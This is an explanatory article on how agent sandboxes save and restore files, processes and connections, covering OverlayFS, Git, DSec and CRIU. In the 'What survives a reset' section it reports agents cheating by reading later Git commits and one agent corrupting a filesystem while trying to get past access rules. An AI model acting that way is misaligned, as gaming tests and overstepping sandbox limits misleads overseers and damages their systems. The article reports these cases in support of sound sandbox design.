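# Snapshot, checkpoint and restore mechanisms in AI agent sandboxes

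## What state does an agent sandbox hold, and why return to it?

An AI agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model issues a command, the harness executes it, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the host machine from the agent's mistakes. Snapshot, checkpoint and restore mechanisms save part of a sandbox's state and bring it back later, sometimes in many copies at once. Evaluators use them to give every attempt at a task the same starting point, and training systems use them to try several continuations from one point. The four main methods are container images with layered filesystems, process checkpointing, virtual machine snapshots, and forking a live sandbox.

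In one turn, the model replies, its commands run and the results come back. A whole attempt is called a trajectory, or a rollout in training. The agent context is the conversation and notes the model uses to choose its next action. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for saving agent sandboxes, distinguishes agent programs that run inside the sandbox from those that run outside and send commands in. A complete copy of the sandbox includes the conversation if the agent runs inside it; otherwise, the harness has to save the conversation separately and keep it in sync with the sandbox.

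### Five commands and what they leave behind

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a small web application. It clones the repository, installs a missing package with `pip install`, runs `export PORT=8080` so that later programs can find the port number, starts the web server in the background, and logs in to a remote issue tracker. These five steps affect the agent context, files, the memory of running processes, the operating system's records about those processes, the shell and terminal, anything that depends on the clock or random numbers, and someone else's computer.

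The cloned repository sits in the working directory, but the installed package usually goes into a system directory, so a harness that copies back only the working directory misses the package. A copy of the disk can also lack the agent's latest writes if it is made before they reach the storage device. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains that a write goes first to a cache in memory, and the system marks the data as "dirty" until it reaches the device.

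The exported variable is not in any file. A process is a running program with its own memory and its own number, the process ID. According to the Linux manual's *environ(7)*, environment variables are strings that each process holds and that a new process copies from its parent. So `PORT` lasts as long as the shell process does, and the web server, which the shell started, has its own copy. Whether the variable survives into the next turn depends on the harness. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation, the developer's application keeps one shell process alive across commands, so the working directory and the variables carry over. A harness that opened a new shell for every command would lose the export immediately. Other agents operate a whole terminal. *Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of command-line tasks, distributes one such agent, which *Toward Generalist Autonomous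 Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) takes as its starting point. This agent types keystrokes into a persistent terminal session, so the state also includes the text on the screen and any program waiting at a prompt for an answer.

The web server keeps most of its state in memory, including loaded code, cached data and a partly answered request. The system divides memory into fixed-size blocks called pages, commonly 4 KiB each, and a page table for each process maps the addresses the program uses to physical pages. The kernel, the core of the operating system that talks to the hardware, holds other parts of the server's state, such as the process ID, the list of open files and the sockets, which are the endpoints of network connections. A program refers to an open file or socket by a small number called a file descriptor. If the server's memory were saved to a file and later loaded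 into a new process, it would still contain "descriptor 7", but the kernel would have no matching open file or socket for that process. The *DeltaBox* paper (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), which describes a sandbox designed for fast rollback, includes the Python interpreter, loaded indexes, open descriptors and helper threads in an agent's process state. Together these make a sandbox "warm", or ready to act without a slow start.

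The server also writes timestamps to its log and uses random numbers to generate session cookies. After a restore, the clock may have jumped, and two copies of the same process may generate the same cookie.

Finally, logging in to the issue tracker leaves a token inside the sandbox and a session record on the tracker's own machines. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies state by ownership. Files and processes in the sandbox are local state, while remote state belongs to the service provider, and the agent can read or change it only through the service's interface. A copy of the sandbox therefore contains the token but not the session record.

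### Containers, virtual machines and copy-on-write

Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. Docker's *What is a container?* describes a container as an ordinary process that runs in isolation, with its own filesystem and its own view of processes and network. Its files come from a read-only package called an image. All containers on a machine share that machine's kernel, so a container has no operating system to boot and starts in about a second. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and boots its own operating system with its own kernel, so it is more strongly isolated but slower to start. A microVM is a pared-down virtual machine with few emulated devices.

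The choice between a container and a virtual machine determines where the kernel's records about the web server are. With a container, they are in the host's kernel among the records of every other program on the machine, so a tool has to pick them out one by one to save them. With a virtual machine, they are in the guest's memory, so a copy of that memory includes them.

Copying everything is slow, and most copying mechanisms avoid it with one trick, copy-on-write: two copies share the same data, and the system duplicates a piece only when one of them changes it. The standard case is `fork`, the Linux operation by which a process makes a duplicate of itself. Parent and child have separate memory with the same content, yet the Linux manual's *fork(2)* gives as the only cost the time and memory for duplicating the page tables and creating a record for the new process. A server with 1 GiB of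 memory has 262,144 pages of 4 KiB. If the child then writes to a thousand of them, the kernel copies about 4 MB and the rest stays common. (The duplicate is less than perfect. Parent and child share the reading position in files that were open at the fork, so when one reads on, the other's position moves too.)

Containers apply the same idea to files. Many containers share one image, and each keeps its own changes in a thin writable layer. The saving can be large because an agent changes little at a time. Dong and colleagues measured agents searching for software fixes and found that one step changed, on average, 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the filesystem.

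### The pair s = (e, h)

A compact notation, adapted from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, a training system that resumes coding attempts partway through, helps to keep the conversation and the world apart. After t turns the state of an attempt is

sₜ = (eₜ, hₜ)

where e is the environment, everything outside the conversation that later commands can depend on, and h is the agent context. One turn then consists of three steps:

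1. aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ). The model, with policy π, draws its reply and commands aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the context alone.
2. (eₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | eₜ, aₜ). The commands run, change the environment and return output o. This step can be random too, since timing and networks vary.
3. hₜ₊₁ = Update(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). The harness adds commands and output to the context, or summarises them.

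The model has no direct access to e, only the output of past commands. If the environment changes without any output showing it, h does not reflect the change until a later command happens to reveal it.

Save(sₜ) stores a copy cₜ of this pair, and Restore(cₜ) yields a new state (e′, h′). A faithful restore gives e′ = eₜ and h′ = hₜ. Real mechanisms cover only part of e, and that part varies by mechanism. In the running example, if a restore brings back files but no processes, the server is running according to the context but not in the environment.

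The natural time to save a sandbox is between turns. Liu and colleagues point out that partway through a turn, the model has already committed to all of that turn's commands, so it has no context matching the half-finished environment to continue from.

Sometimes a harness should not restore h exactly. Guo and colleagues note that if the agent keeps its full history after a rollback, the history records effects that no longer exist, but if the harness deletes it, the agent loses the evidence of what failed. One solution is to restore eₜ and give the model hₜ plus a note about the failed attempt. The second attempt is then better informed, but it is no longer a repetition of the first.

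### Why cutting the conversation used to be enough

When a language model writes a proof or answers a question, e does not change, so the whole state is h, which is text. You can save the state by keeping the text and restore it by feeding the text up to the chosen point back to the model. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) defines a reset this way, with a partial sentence as the state, and notes that reinforcement learning, the training of a model by reward, has more often had to assume that every attempt starts from the beginning. *VinePPO* (2024) uses resets on mathematics problems, sampling several continuations from an intermediate step and averaging their results to estimate how good that step was. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model locates its own first wrong step, goes back to the text before it and tries several alternatives.

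In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) adapted Monte Carlo tree search for language agents. This method builds a tree of states and repeatedly returns to promising ones to try other actions. They acknowledged that the search ordinarily needs a way to undo steps, which can be a strong assumption, but argued that for many language tasks it can do this by pasting in the earlier text. Each node in their tree holds the task, actions and observations as text. They also limited themselves to tasks where going back is feasible, a condition that a Linux machine does not meet by itself.

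Suppose the conversation in the running example is rolled back to the moment before the first command, but the sandbox is not. The model starts again and tries to clone the repository, but `git` stops with an error because the directory already exists. It then tries to start the web server, which fails because the old one still occupies port 8080. The leftover package causes a problem that is harder to notice, because a solution that doesn't install it passes its tests in this sandbox and fails on a clean machine.

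Anthropic documents this limit for its coding agent Claude Code. The rewind menu can restore the conversation, the code or both, but restoring the code undoes only edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools. It does not undo changes made by shell commands, so a rewind would leave the clone and the package in place.

A harness cannot easily determine from a command's text what it would have to undo. Wu and colleagues examined 12,483 shell commands from agents working on Terminal-Bench. Only 5.3% explicitly redirected output to a file, and 1.0% explicitly started something in the background. But a command that runs a Python script may rewrite many files or only print a line. They also found that more than 75% of turns left nothing that a later recovery would need, but the command text does not show which turns those are.

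A crash produces the opposite mismatch, in which h survives but e is lost. Wu and colleagues took 50 tasks that an agent had solved, injected one failure at a random point in each, and resumed from the chat history alone. When they replayed the original commands, 6% of the tasks succeeded. With a live model, 28% succeeded, presumably because the model sometimes noticed what was missing and rebuilt it.

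### Four uses, four rhythms

How much a save or a restore may cost depends on how often a harness needs one.

| Use | When the harness saves | When it restores | Copies it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset between tasks | Once, before any attempt | At the start of each attempt | One per task |
| Recovery after a crash | Often, up to every turn | Only after a failure | The latest |
| Many attempts from one start | Once per starting state | Many times at once | One per starting state |
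| Branching from mid-attempt | At every possible branch point, up to every turn | Whenever the search goes back | Many |

A reset is the least demanding way to return to an earlier state. The harness starts a container from an image and removes it when the task ends. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) evaluates agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 this way, with an isolated Docker environment for each task, three independent trials per task and a five-hour limit per trial. The harness doesn't need to save any state during a trial, but the average of the three trials means little unless they all start from the same state.

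Crash recovery, by contrast, involves many saves and few restores. Wu and colleagues recorded Terminal-Bench runs that averaged 117 turns per task, with a median turn of 3.34 seconds. Starting over after a failure multiplied the median time to a solution by 1.81 in replay and by 1.55 with a live model. Cloud providers also sell spare capacity cheaply as spot machines, which they may reclaim at short notice. In this variant of crash recovery, the harness saves when the notice arrives and restores on another machine.

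Running many attempts from one starting state differs from a reset mainly because the copies must exist at the same time. Best-of-N sampling runs N attempts and keeps the best. Training methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) run a group of attempts at the same task and score each against the others. Dong and colleagues put N in the tens to low hundreds, and training needs that many copies again at every step. The attempts often start from a warm sandbox, which an image of the files alone cannot reproduce.

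Branching requires frequent saves and restores, and it must keep old copies because a search may return to any of them. In *TreeFlex* (2026), each node of the search tree stores environment state, such as a snapshot of the repository, together with the conversation or a summary of it, and going back to a node restores the workspace. Wu and colleagues calculate a median of 17 save requests per second for a host with 100 sandboxes if the harness saves after every turn. They also describe two related techniques. In speculative execution, the harness runs a guessed next action in a fork of the sandbox and discards the fork if the model chooses a different action. The harness can also offer rollback to the agent as a tool, so that after a botched installation the agent can request an earlier state instead of cleaning up by hand.

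## What do container images and layered filesystems restore?

A reset between tasks only has to restore the files that the task started with, and a container image stores exactly those. Docker, a common tool for running containers, builds an image from a list of instructions called a Dockerfile. According to Docker's *Storage drivers*, each instruction that changes files adds a layer, which contains only the differences from the layer below. Suppose a Dockerfile starts from Ubuntu, copies in an application, runs `make` to build it and then deletes a cache directory. The deletion adds a layer that hides the cache but does not remove it from the layer below, so the cache still adds to the size of the image, and anyone who unpacks the image can read it.

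The layers of a finished image are read-only. When Docker starts a container, it adds an empty writable layer on top, which holds the container's file changes. Deleting the container deletes this layer and leaves the image untouched. To reset the container, the harness therefore discards the writable layer and starts again with an empty one, without copying any files back. Extra containers from the same image also take almost no additional disk space at first. In Docker's own demonstration, five containers share a 7.75 MB image, and their writable layers take up 0 bytes because nothing has been written to them yet.

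### How OverlayFS finds, copies and hides files

On Linux, the kernel feature that usually presents the layers as one directory tree is OverlayFS. It combines a writable directory, the upper layer, with one or more read-only directories, the lower layers. (Docker has recently replaced the component that manages these layers, called overlay2, but its successor uses OverlayFS as well.) Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, the kernel's documentation of the feature, gives the rules for looking up a name:

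1. If the upper layer has a file with that name, the program gets that file, and any versions further down stay hidden.
2. If not, the kernel goes down through the lower layers and uses the first version it finds.
3. If the name belongs to a directory in several layers, the kernel merges their lists of contents.

Reading a file copies nothing. Opening a file for writing triggers a copy-up if the file exists only in a lower layer, even if the program then changes nothing. The kernel creates any missing parent directories in the upper layer, creates a new file there with the same owner, permissions and timestamps, and copies the data into it. From then on, the program works on the copy. By default, changing a file's owner or permissions also triggers a copy-up, so running `chown -R` on a repository copies the whole repository. The optional `metacopy` setting postpones copying the data until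 a program opens the file for writing.

The kernel can't delete a file from a read-only layer, so it records the deletion in the upper layer with a whiteout, a special file with the same name. When a lookup reaches a whiteout, it stops and reports that the file doesn't exist. A directory marked "opaque" similarly hides everything in the lower layers' directories of the same name.

Copy-up can leave a running program reading an old version of a file. Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver* describes a program that opens a file for reading and then opens it again for writing. The second open triggers a copy-up, so the first file descriptor still refers to the old version in the image while the second refers to the new copy. Similarly, a server that keeps a settings file from the image open may keep reading the old settings after an agent has edited them.

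### Three changes to one container

Suppose the web application from the earlier example comes in an image with three layers: the operating system, Python with its packages, and the application. The application layer includes an outdated configuration file and a 400 MB test database. The agent installs a package, deletes the configuration file and changes one byte in the database.

| Change | What the upper layer gains | Space it takes |
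|---|---|---|
| Install a package | The package's new files and their parent directories | The size of the package |
| Delete the configuration file | One whiteout | Almost nothing |
| Change one byte of the database | A full copy of the database | 400 MB |

The package's files go into a directory that already exists in the Python layer. The kernel creates a directory with the same name in the upper layer and merges the two, so Python finds both old and new packages. If the agent had upgraded a package instead, the upper layer would also contain whiteouts for files that the new version no longer has.

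The third change copies the whole database because OverlayFS tracks layers by file, so it can't take one block from the upper layer and the rest from below. This happens only at the first write, but each container makes its own copy. If a hundred attempts run in parallel and each test suite writes to the database, the copies take up 40 GB.

When the harness deletes the container, the package, the whiteout and the changed database disappear. The next container starts with the original database and the old configuration file.

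### Copying blocks instead of whole files

A disk stores a file in small blocks, often 4 KiB each, and the filesystem keeps a list of which blocks belong to which file. Copy-on-write can work on these individual blocks. The XFS and Btrfs filesystems support reflinks, which create a new file whose list initially points to the old file's blocks. When a program changes one of the files, the filesystem writes the changed block somewhere new and updates only that file's list. The one-byte change then uses about 4 KiB of new storage instead of 400 MB, and a hundred attempts use about 0.4 MB in total.

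OverlayFS can use this technique too, if the filesystem underneath supports it. Dong and colleagues run it on XFS so that a copy-up shares the unchanged parts of a file with the original.

ZFS and Btrfs can also snapshot a whole filesystem. They never overwrite a block that a snapshot still uses, so taking a snapshot mostly means keeping the old lists of blocks. Wu and colleagues measured ZFS snapshots after several kinds of change, including 100 MB of modified data and a thousand new files, and no snapshot took longer than 22 milliseconds.

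OverlayBD applies the idea one level lower, to a virtual machine's disk, where it works with blocks instead of files. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which uses OverlayBD for the writable disks of its microVMs. A snapshot of such a disk saves the changed blocks without repacking the files they belong to.

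Copying whole files is wasteful when they are large, but OverlayFS saves memory because containers that read the same file from a shared layer also share one cached copy. Huang and colleagues point out that with virtual disks, the host may cache the data and every guest may cache it again. These duplicates can use a lot of memory on a machine with hundreds of sandboxes. DeepSeek uses a separate technique to let microVMs share the host's copy.

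### Saving files in the middle of a task

A container image restores a sandbox to its state at the start of a task. To return to a point partway through, the harness has to save the agent's changes, and the methods for doing this differ in which files they include.

Many coding agents use Git to restore files, because the task is usually already in a Git repository. Dong and colleagues name two open-source examples, SWE-agent and OpenHands, which run outside the sandbox and use Git to reset the repository inside it. The command `git reset --hard` returns tracked files to a saved commit, but it normally leaves new files that haven't been added to Git. `git clean` removes those, but by default it leaves files on the project's ignore list, such as build products, local databases and downloaded dependencies. Neither command affects packages installed in system directories, because those are outside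 the repository.

Some coding assistants track their own edits instead. Claude Code backs up a file just before one of the agent's editing tools changes it. A rewind restores these backups and deletes files that the tools created. It can undo a shell command's changes only in files that the agent has also changed with an editing tool. According to Anthropic, a rewind also misses most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. It skips symbolic links and hard links, including the hard links that the JavaScript package manager pnpm uses to put files in place. Kiro, another coding assistant, keeps its checkpoints in a hidden repository, does not track files outside the working directory and deletes the checkpoints when the session ends.

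These gaps are easier to accept in an assistant than in a training harness. An assistant often works in a person's own project, where restoring the whole disk would also undo that person's work. A disposable sandbox contains no such work, so a training harness can save and restore everything in it.

The simplest way to save more is to copy a directory. The copy includes ignored files and changes from shell commands, but the harness also copies unchanged files every time. `docker commit` saves the container's writable layer as a new image layer, including installed packages and anything else programs wrote there. By default, Docker pauses the container's processes during the commit to reduce the chance of saving half-written data. The commit leaves out mounted volumes, which Docker stores outside the layers. A filesystem snapshot includes all the files on a single filesystem, but not those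 on other filesystems.

The times in this table are ranges from Dong and colleagues. The Git times are for a worktree, a second checkout of the repository in another directory.

| Method | What it saves | Files it omits | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Tracked files in one repository | Ignored files and everything outside the repository | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Edit-tracking rewind | Files that the agent's editing tools changed | Most changes from shell commands, most subagent edits, linked files | No figure | No figure |
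| Directory copy | Everything in one directory | Everything outside it | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| `docker commit` | The container's writable layer | Mounted volumes | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s, including a restart |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Everything on one filesystem or virtual disk | Everything on other filesystems | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |

None of these methods saves a running process. If the harness commits the example container after the fifth command and starts a new one from the resulting image, the new container has the cloned repository and the package, but not the running web server, its sockets or the `PORT` variable.

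Recreating processes can take much longer than restoring files. Dong and colleagues tested a harness that copied directories and then repeated the agent's earlier actions to recreate the processes. Copying files took 4% of the 14.2-second restore, restarting the agent and loading its indexes took 45%, and repeating the actions took 51%.

### Why a harness can't add layers forever

A harness could use OverlayFS to save after every turn by making the current writable layer read-only and putting a new one on top. It could then return to an earlier turn by removing the layers added since, though two restrictions complicate this approach.

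Docker's overlay2 storage driver supports up to 128 lower layers. The Terminal-Bench runs that Wu and colleagues recorded averaged 117 turns, so a harness that added a layer per turn would leave only 11 layers for the image in an average run, and runs of more than 128 turns would exceed the limit. Tall stacks also slow down lookups, since the kernel may have to search many layers for a file. The mount command has a maximum length too, so Docker gives layers short aliases to stay below it.

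The other restriction is that OverlayFS fixes the stack of layers at mount time. To change the stack, the harness has to unmount the filesystem and mount it again, which Dong and colleagues note is impossible while the agent has files or working directories open in it. A running shell always has a working directory, so in practice the harness has to stop the agent's processes first. (DeltaFS, the modified OverlayFS in Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox, can switch layers at run time.) Brown warns that editing the lower directories while the overlay is mounted gives undefined results, so the harness can't get around the restriction that way.

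### How SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench start a task

Neither restriction matters much for resets, because the harness chooses the layers before the agent starts. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs from public code repositories, uses a separate image for each task. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, explains that each sandbox has to contain the repository exactly as it was before the developers merged their fix. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes three levels of images: a base image with common software, about 60 environment images with different Python setups, and an instance image for each task.

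Layers that store whole files can take up a lot of space when there are many images. The images for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks, take up 240 GiB, according to LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025), although the tasks come from only twelve repositories. Each instance layer contains a full checkout, even though two versions of a repository from a few weeks apart are nearly identical. LogicStar, a company that builds coding agents, reorganised the images into one chronological chain per repository, so that each layer contains only the changes since the previous task. The Django web framework had so many tasks that its chain exceeded Docker's limit of 125 layers per image, and LogicStar had to split it in two.

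At first, Git's storage format cancelled out the savings. Git bundles thousands of small objects into large packfiles, and Docker treats each new packfile as an entirely new file of several hundred megabytes. LogicStar gave each task a small packfile with only the new objects. This, along with removing leftover installers and caches, reduced the total to 31 GiB, which compresses to a 5 GiB archive.

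Two teams that build an image from the same Dockerfile may reset the same task to different files. If the Dockerfile installs a package without fixing its version, a later build may install a newer release. Sharing the finished image avoids this, and teams can check that they have the same one because Docker identifies each layer with a cryptographic hash.

Evaluation setups also differ in where they test the agent's work, so the same attempt could pass in one and fail in another. SWE-bench's own evaluation script takes a file of the agents' proposed code changes and tests each change in a new container created from the task's image. If the agent installed a missing package but did not add it to the project's requirements, the package is absent during the test. NVIDIA's evaluation software instead runs the tests in the sandbox where the agent worked, so the package is still there, along with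 any other side effects of the agent's work.

Terminal-Bench tasks also start from a clean container, as in the *LongHorizon-Harness* evaluation described earlier. But a task's result may be an installed program or a running service, which a harness can't extract as a code change, so the tests have to examine the container the agent leaves behind.

### How DSec puts layers together

DeepSeek's platform, DSec, has to do this for far more tasks. Huang and colleagues report that one unit of about 160 machines starts around 3 million sandboxes a day for training and evaluation. DSec divides each sandbox's contents into a base image with the operating system, a workspace with the task's repository and dependencies, and toolkits such as the agent's own software. In one week, its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces.

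DSec stores the base image, workspace and toolkits as separate read-only layers and combines them when it creates the sandbox. The base image goes at the bottom, followed by the workspace, the toolkits and finally the writable layer. For k toolkits and N workspaces, the work of updating the toolkits grows as k. If each combination were a single image, the work would grow as k × N, because updating one toolkit could mean rebuilding the image for every workspace that uses it. Combining the layers this way took a change of about 30 lines to Docker's code, which inserts the extra layers just before the mount, while the stack can still be changed.

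Huang and colleagues considered two simpler designs. A harness could mount each toolkit as a host directory, but this would hide any files already at that location, and some tools fail if they can't write to their own directory. The harness could also unpack an archive into each new sandbox, but in a test with the same recorded sequence of tool calls, this took 79 minutes from start to finish, compared with 45 minutes for mounting layers.

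DSec also fetches file contents from shared storage only when a program reads them, rather than downloading whole images, because containers read only a small part of each image. Across samples for five programming languages, they read between 4.2% and 13.3% of the data. DSec keeps the writable layer on the local disk. When Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers on ten machines, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes with on-demand fetching, compared with over an hour when each machine first downloaded complete images.

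DSec can save a sandbox partway through with `pack_diff`, which takes a snapshot of the disk changes and can start a new sandbox from them. DeepSeek uses it to let agents build training environments. One agent installs the software and prepares the task, and its disk state becomes the starting point for other agents. The first agent may have had the reference solution, so DSec removes leftover data from the writable layer before packing it. Deleting the solution in a later layer would hide it but leave it in the image, like the cache directory in the Dockerfile example.

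### The command log

DSec used to have another recovery mechanism. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on one of its language models, describes a log for each sandbox that records every command and its result in order. DeepSeek needed this log because training jobs on its GPUs are often interrupted. The agent's control program ran inside the training job and stopped with it, while the sandbox kept running elsewhere.

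When the job resumed, the control program went through its commands again, but DSec returned the recorded results for commands that had already finished. This was faster than rerunning them and prevented damage from repeating commands that should run only once, such as one that appends a line to a file. The log restored h to match e, which still existed. If the sandbox had been lost, the recorded outputs alone would not have recreated its files. *DeepSeek-V4* also lists exact replay of past sessions among the log's purposes. Rerunning the commands in a fresh sandbox can reproduce a session exactly only if they behave the same way the second time.

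Since version 4.1 of the model, DeepSeek has also run the control program on DSec, and Huang and colleagues write that recovery no longer needs the log. During an interruption, DSec pauses the sandboxes. For a container, it freezes the processes and moves much of their memory to disk, so the server and the shell variables survive. Methods that save only files can't preserve them. Dong and colleagues' comparison of sandbox systems lists DSec as restoring by replay and saving neither files nor processes, which matches the old log-based recovery but not the paused sandboxes or the disk snapshots.

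### What survives a reset

Deleting a container removes its writable layer, but an attempt can leave traces elsewhere, most often in a shared volume. Docker recommends volumes for data that should outlive a container or that several containers need. A package cache fits this use because it saves each attempt from downloading the same files again. But if an agent builds a modified version of a library and the package manager caches it, the next attempt will install the modified version even though it starts from a clean image. A harness can prevent this by mounting the cache read-only or by giving each attempt its own copy-on-write copy.

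Reusing containers causes a similar problem. For short tasks such as running a single script, DSec keeps a pool of ready containers and cleans them after each use instead of replacing them. Huang and colleagues call this cleanup "best-effort", which is a weaker guarantee than deleting the writable layer.

Sometimes attempts that start from the same image differ only in speed. The host keeps recently read files in memory, and containers from the same image share them, so the first attempt may read files slowly from disk while later ones read them from memory. If a task has a tight time limit, that difference could decide whether an attempt passes.

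A reset also restores any mistakes in the image. LogicStar warns that the simplest way to shrink the SWE-bench images, storing the latest version of each repository and checking out the older commit, would leave later commits in the Git history, including the developers' own fixes. Agents have found such commits and used them to cheat. Resetting the container doesn't remove these commits, because they are part of the image.

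Huang and colleagues saw agents also look for answers outside the task's files, including in the platform's logs and internal communication channels. DeepSeek responded with access rules that apply even to an agent with administrator rights inside its sandbox. One agent tried to get around the rules with a low-level disk operation, which corrupted the filesystem and forced it to shut down. Deleting that agent's container would not have repaired the damage, because the corruption was in the filesystem's own records, not in a layer's files.

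## How does CRIU save and restore running processes?

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves and restores running processes, such as the web server and the shell that held the `PORT` variable. Restoring a container's files doesn't bring these back. CRIU writes the state of the processes to a set of files and later creates equivalent processes from them. These files are called images, but they are unrelated to container images. CRIU runs in userspace, meaning it is an ordinary program outside the kernel, so it has to collect and rebuild the state piece by piece.

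### What happens during a dump

CRIU calls a save a dump. It gets most of its information from `/proc`, a directory where the kernel presents its records about each process as files. CRIU's *Checkpoint/Restore*, the project's design overview, describes these steps:

1. CRIU starts from one process ID, finds all threads and child processes below it, and stops each one as it goes.
2. It reads the list of memory areas, the open file descriptors and the processor registers, which include the address of the next instruction.
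3. It injects a small program, called the parasite, into each process to extract what is only accessible from inside, mainly the contents of memory.
4. It removes the parasite, puts the original code back and detaches from the process.

CRIU injects the parasite through ptrace, the kernel interface that debuggers use. It first overwrites a few bytes at the instruction where the process stopped, so that the process calls the kernel to allocate new memory. It then copies the parasite into that memory and makes the process run it. The parasite sends the process's memory pages through pipes to CRIU, which writes them to the image files. After a dump, CRIU kills the processes unless the user chooses otherwise.

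According to CRIU's *Memory dumping and restoring*, when CRIU saves a process's memory, it skips pages that the process has mapped from a file and not changed. A typical example is the code of a shared library, which the kernel can load from the library's file again, so a second copy would waste space.

CRIU's *Dumping files* explains that for an ordinary open file, CRIU records the path, mode (such as read-only) and current position, but not the contents. For pipes and sockets, which have no file on disk behind them, CRIU copies the data waiting inside. It also uses the kernel to check whether two file descriptors refer to the same open file, so a parent and child that shared a reading position after a `fork` share it again after the restore.

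### Rebuilding the processes

To restore, CRIU turns itself into the processes it saved. It first reads the images to find resources that several processes shared, and assigns one process to recreate each resource. Then it calls `fork` repeatedly to recreate the original process tree. The new processes open their files by path, seek to the saved positions, create their sockets and load their memory. Each parent loads its private memory before it forks its children, because this is the only way to make Linux share unchanged pages between them again.

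At this point every new process still contains CRIU's own code and data, possibly at addresses that the original program needs. CRIU can't delete itself, because it would delete the instructions it was running. Instead, it jumps to a small piece of code called the restorer, at an address that neither CRIU nor the original program uses. The restorer removes CRIU's memory and moves the program's memory into place. It also restores the timers, which might have fired too early if restored sooner, and the program's credentials, which had to wait because CRIU needed its own higher privileges. Finally, the restorer makes a system call that loads the saved registers, according to CRIU's developer guide, *GEMINI.md*. The program then continues from the instruction where the dump stopped it.

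CRIU gives each restored process its original process ID (PID), because other programs may have stored it. In the running example, the shell may have stored the web server's ID so that it can stop the server later. CRIU's *When C/R fails* lists an ID already in use by another process as a typical reason for a failed restore. A PID namespace avoids this conflict by giving a group of processes its own numbering. Containers normally have one, so a process can have ID 12 inside the container regardless of its ID on the host.

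After a successful restore, the shell in the example still has `PORT` set, and the web server still has its cached data and is listening on port 8080 again. The server's descriptor 7 again refers to an open file or socket.

### Repairing a TCP connection

A connection to another machine is harder to restore because that machine holds half of the connection's state. In TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, both ends number the bytes they send and must agree on the numbers. The kernel normally picks the starting numbers at random, according to the Linux news site LWN, so a new connection can't replace the old one.

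CRIU restores open TCP connections using a Linux socket feature called repair mode. CRIU's *TCP connection* page explains that on a socket in this mode, `connect` marks the connection as established without sending anything, and `close` discards the socket without notifying the other end. CRIU can then restore the sequence numbers, the data waiting in the send and receive queues, and the options the two ends negotiated when they first connected.

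Between the dump and the restore, the socket doesn't exist. If a packet arrived during that time, the kernel would reply with a reset, which ends the connection. CRIU prevents this with a firewall rule that drops incoming packets, so the other end only experiences a delay. The restored process also needs the same IP address.

Restoring an open TCP connection works well for moving a process to another machine, where the connection stops and continues only once. It works badly for rollback, because a process that keeps running after the dump exchanges more data, and the other end moves past the saved sequence numbers. Two branches also can't both continue the same connection, because the remote machine has only one end of it. CRIU's `--tcp-close` option instead restores the socket in a closed state, so the program has to reconnect.

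### Saving only the memory that changed

A harness that saves after every turn would mostly write the same memory again and again. In an incremental dump, CRIU copies only the pages that changed since the previous dump and takes the rest from the earlier images. CRIU's *Memory changes tracking* describes how it finds them:

1. CRIU tells the kernel to start tracking, and the kernel makes all of the process's pages read-only.
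2. The first write to a page causes a page fault, an interruption that hands control to the kernel. The kernel sets the page's "soft-dirty" bit and makes the page writable again.
3. At the next dump, CRIU reads these bits and copies only the marked pages.

The kernel handles these page faults quickly because the pages are still in physical memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Soft-Dirty PTEs*. In Dong and colleagues' measurements, an average agent step changed 12.2% of memory. At that rate, an incremental dump of a 1 GiB process would write about 125 MiB instead of the full 1 GiB.

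CRIU uses the same tracking to shorten the time that processes spend frozen. A `pre-dump` copies only memory and lets the processes continue. The full dump that follows copies only the pages that changed in the meantime, along with the files, sockets and other state. A pre-dump can't be restored on its own because it contains only memory.

Incremental dumps are less useful for tree search, where a harness keeps going back to earlier states. Guo and colleagues explain that CRIU's first dump after a restore is always a full one, for two reasons. The restored process has new page table entries, and all their soft-dirty bits are set. CRIU also won't build on an earlier image if the process started after that image was made. Linux reuses process IDs, so without this check CRIU might combine a process's changed pages with the old memory of an unrelated process that had the same ID.

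Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, avoids both problems without changing CRIU or the kernel. It clears the soft-dirty bits just before the restored processes resume, while their memory still matches the image. It then changes the image's recorded creation time to just after those processes started, so they pass the check but any process that starts later does not. With 8 GB of memory in use, the first snapshot after a rollback was 11 times as fast as with CRIU's normal incremental mode.

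### Starting before the memory has arrived

In the same 8 GB test, Planarian took incremental snapshots 74 times as fast as a baseline that copied everything, but it rolled back only four times as fast. Rollback sped up less because CRIU still has to reconstruct the whole process, no matter how little of it changed.

CRIU can instead start a process with most of its memory missing and load pages when the process needs them. CRIU's *Userfaultfd* describes this lazy restore, which uses a kernel feature of the same name that lets one program handle another's page faults. When the restored process touches a missing page, it waits while a helper program, the lazy-pages daemon, fetches the page from the image files or from another machine. If no faults occur for some time, the daemon loads the remaining pages in the background. In an example from the slides *Lazy Process Migration*, a 200 MB process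 needs only 116 KB before it can start.

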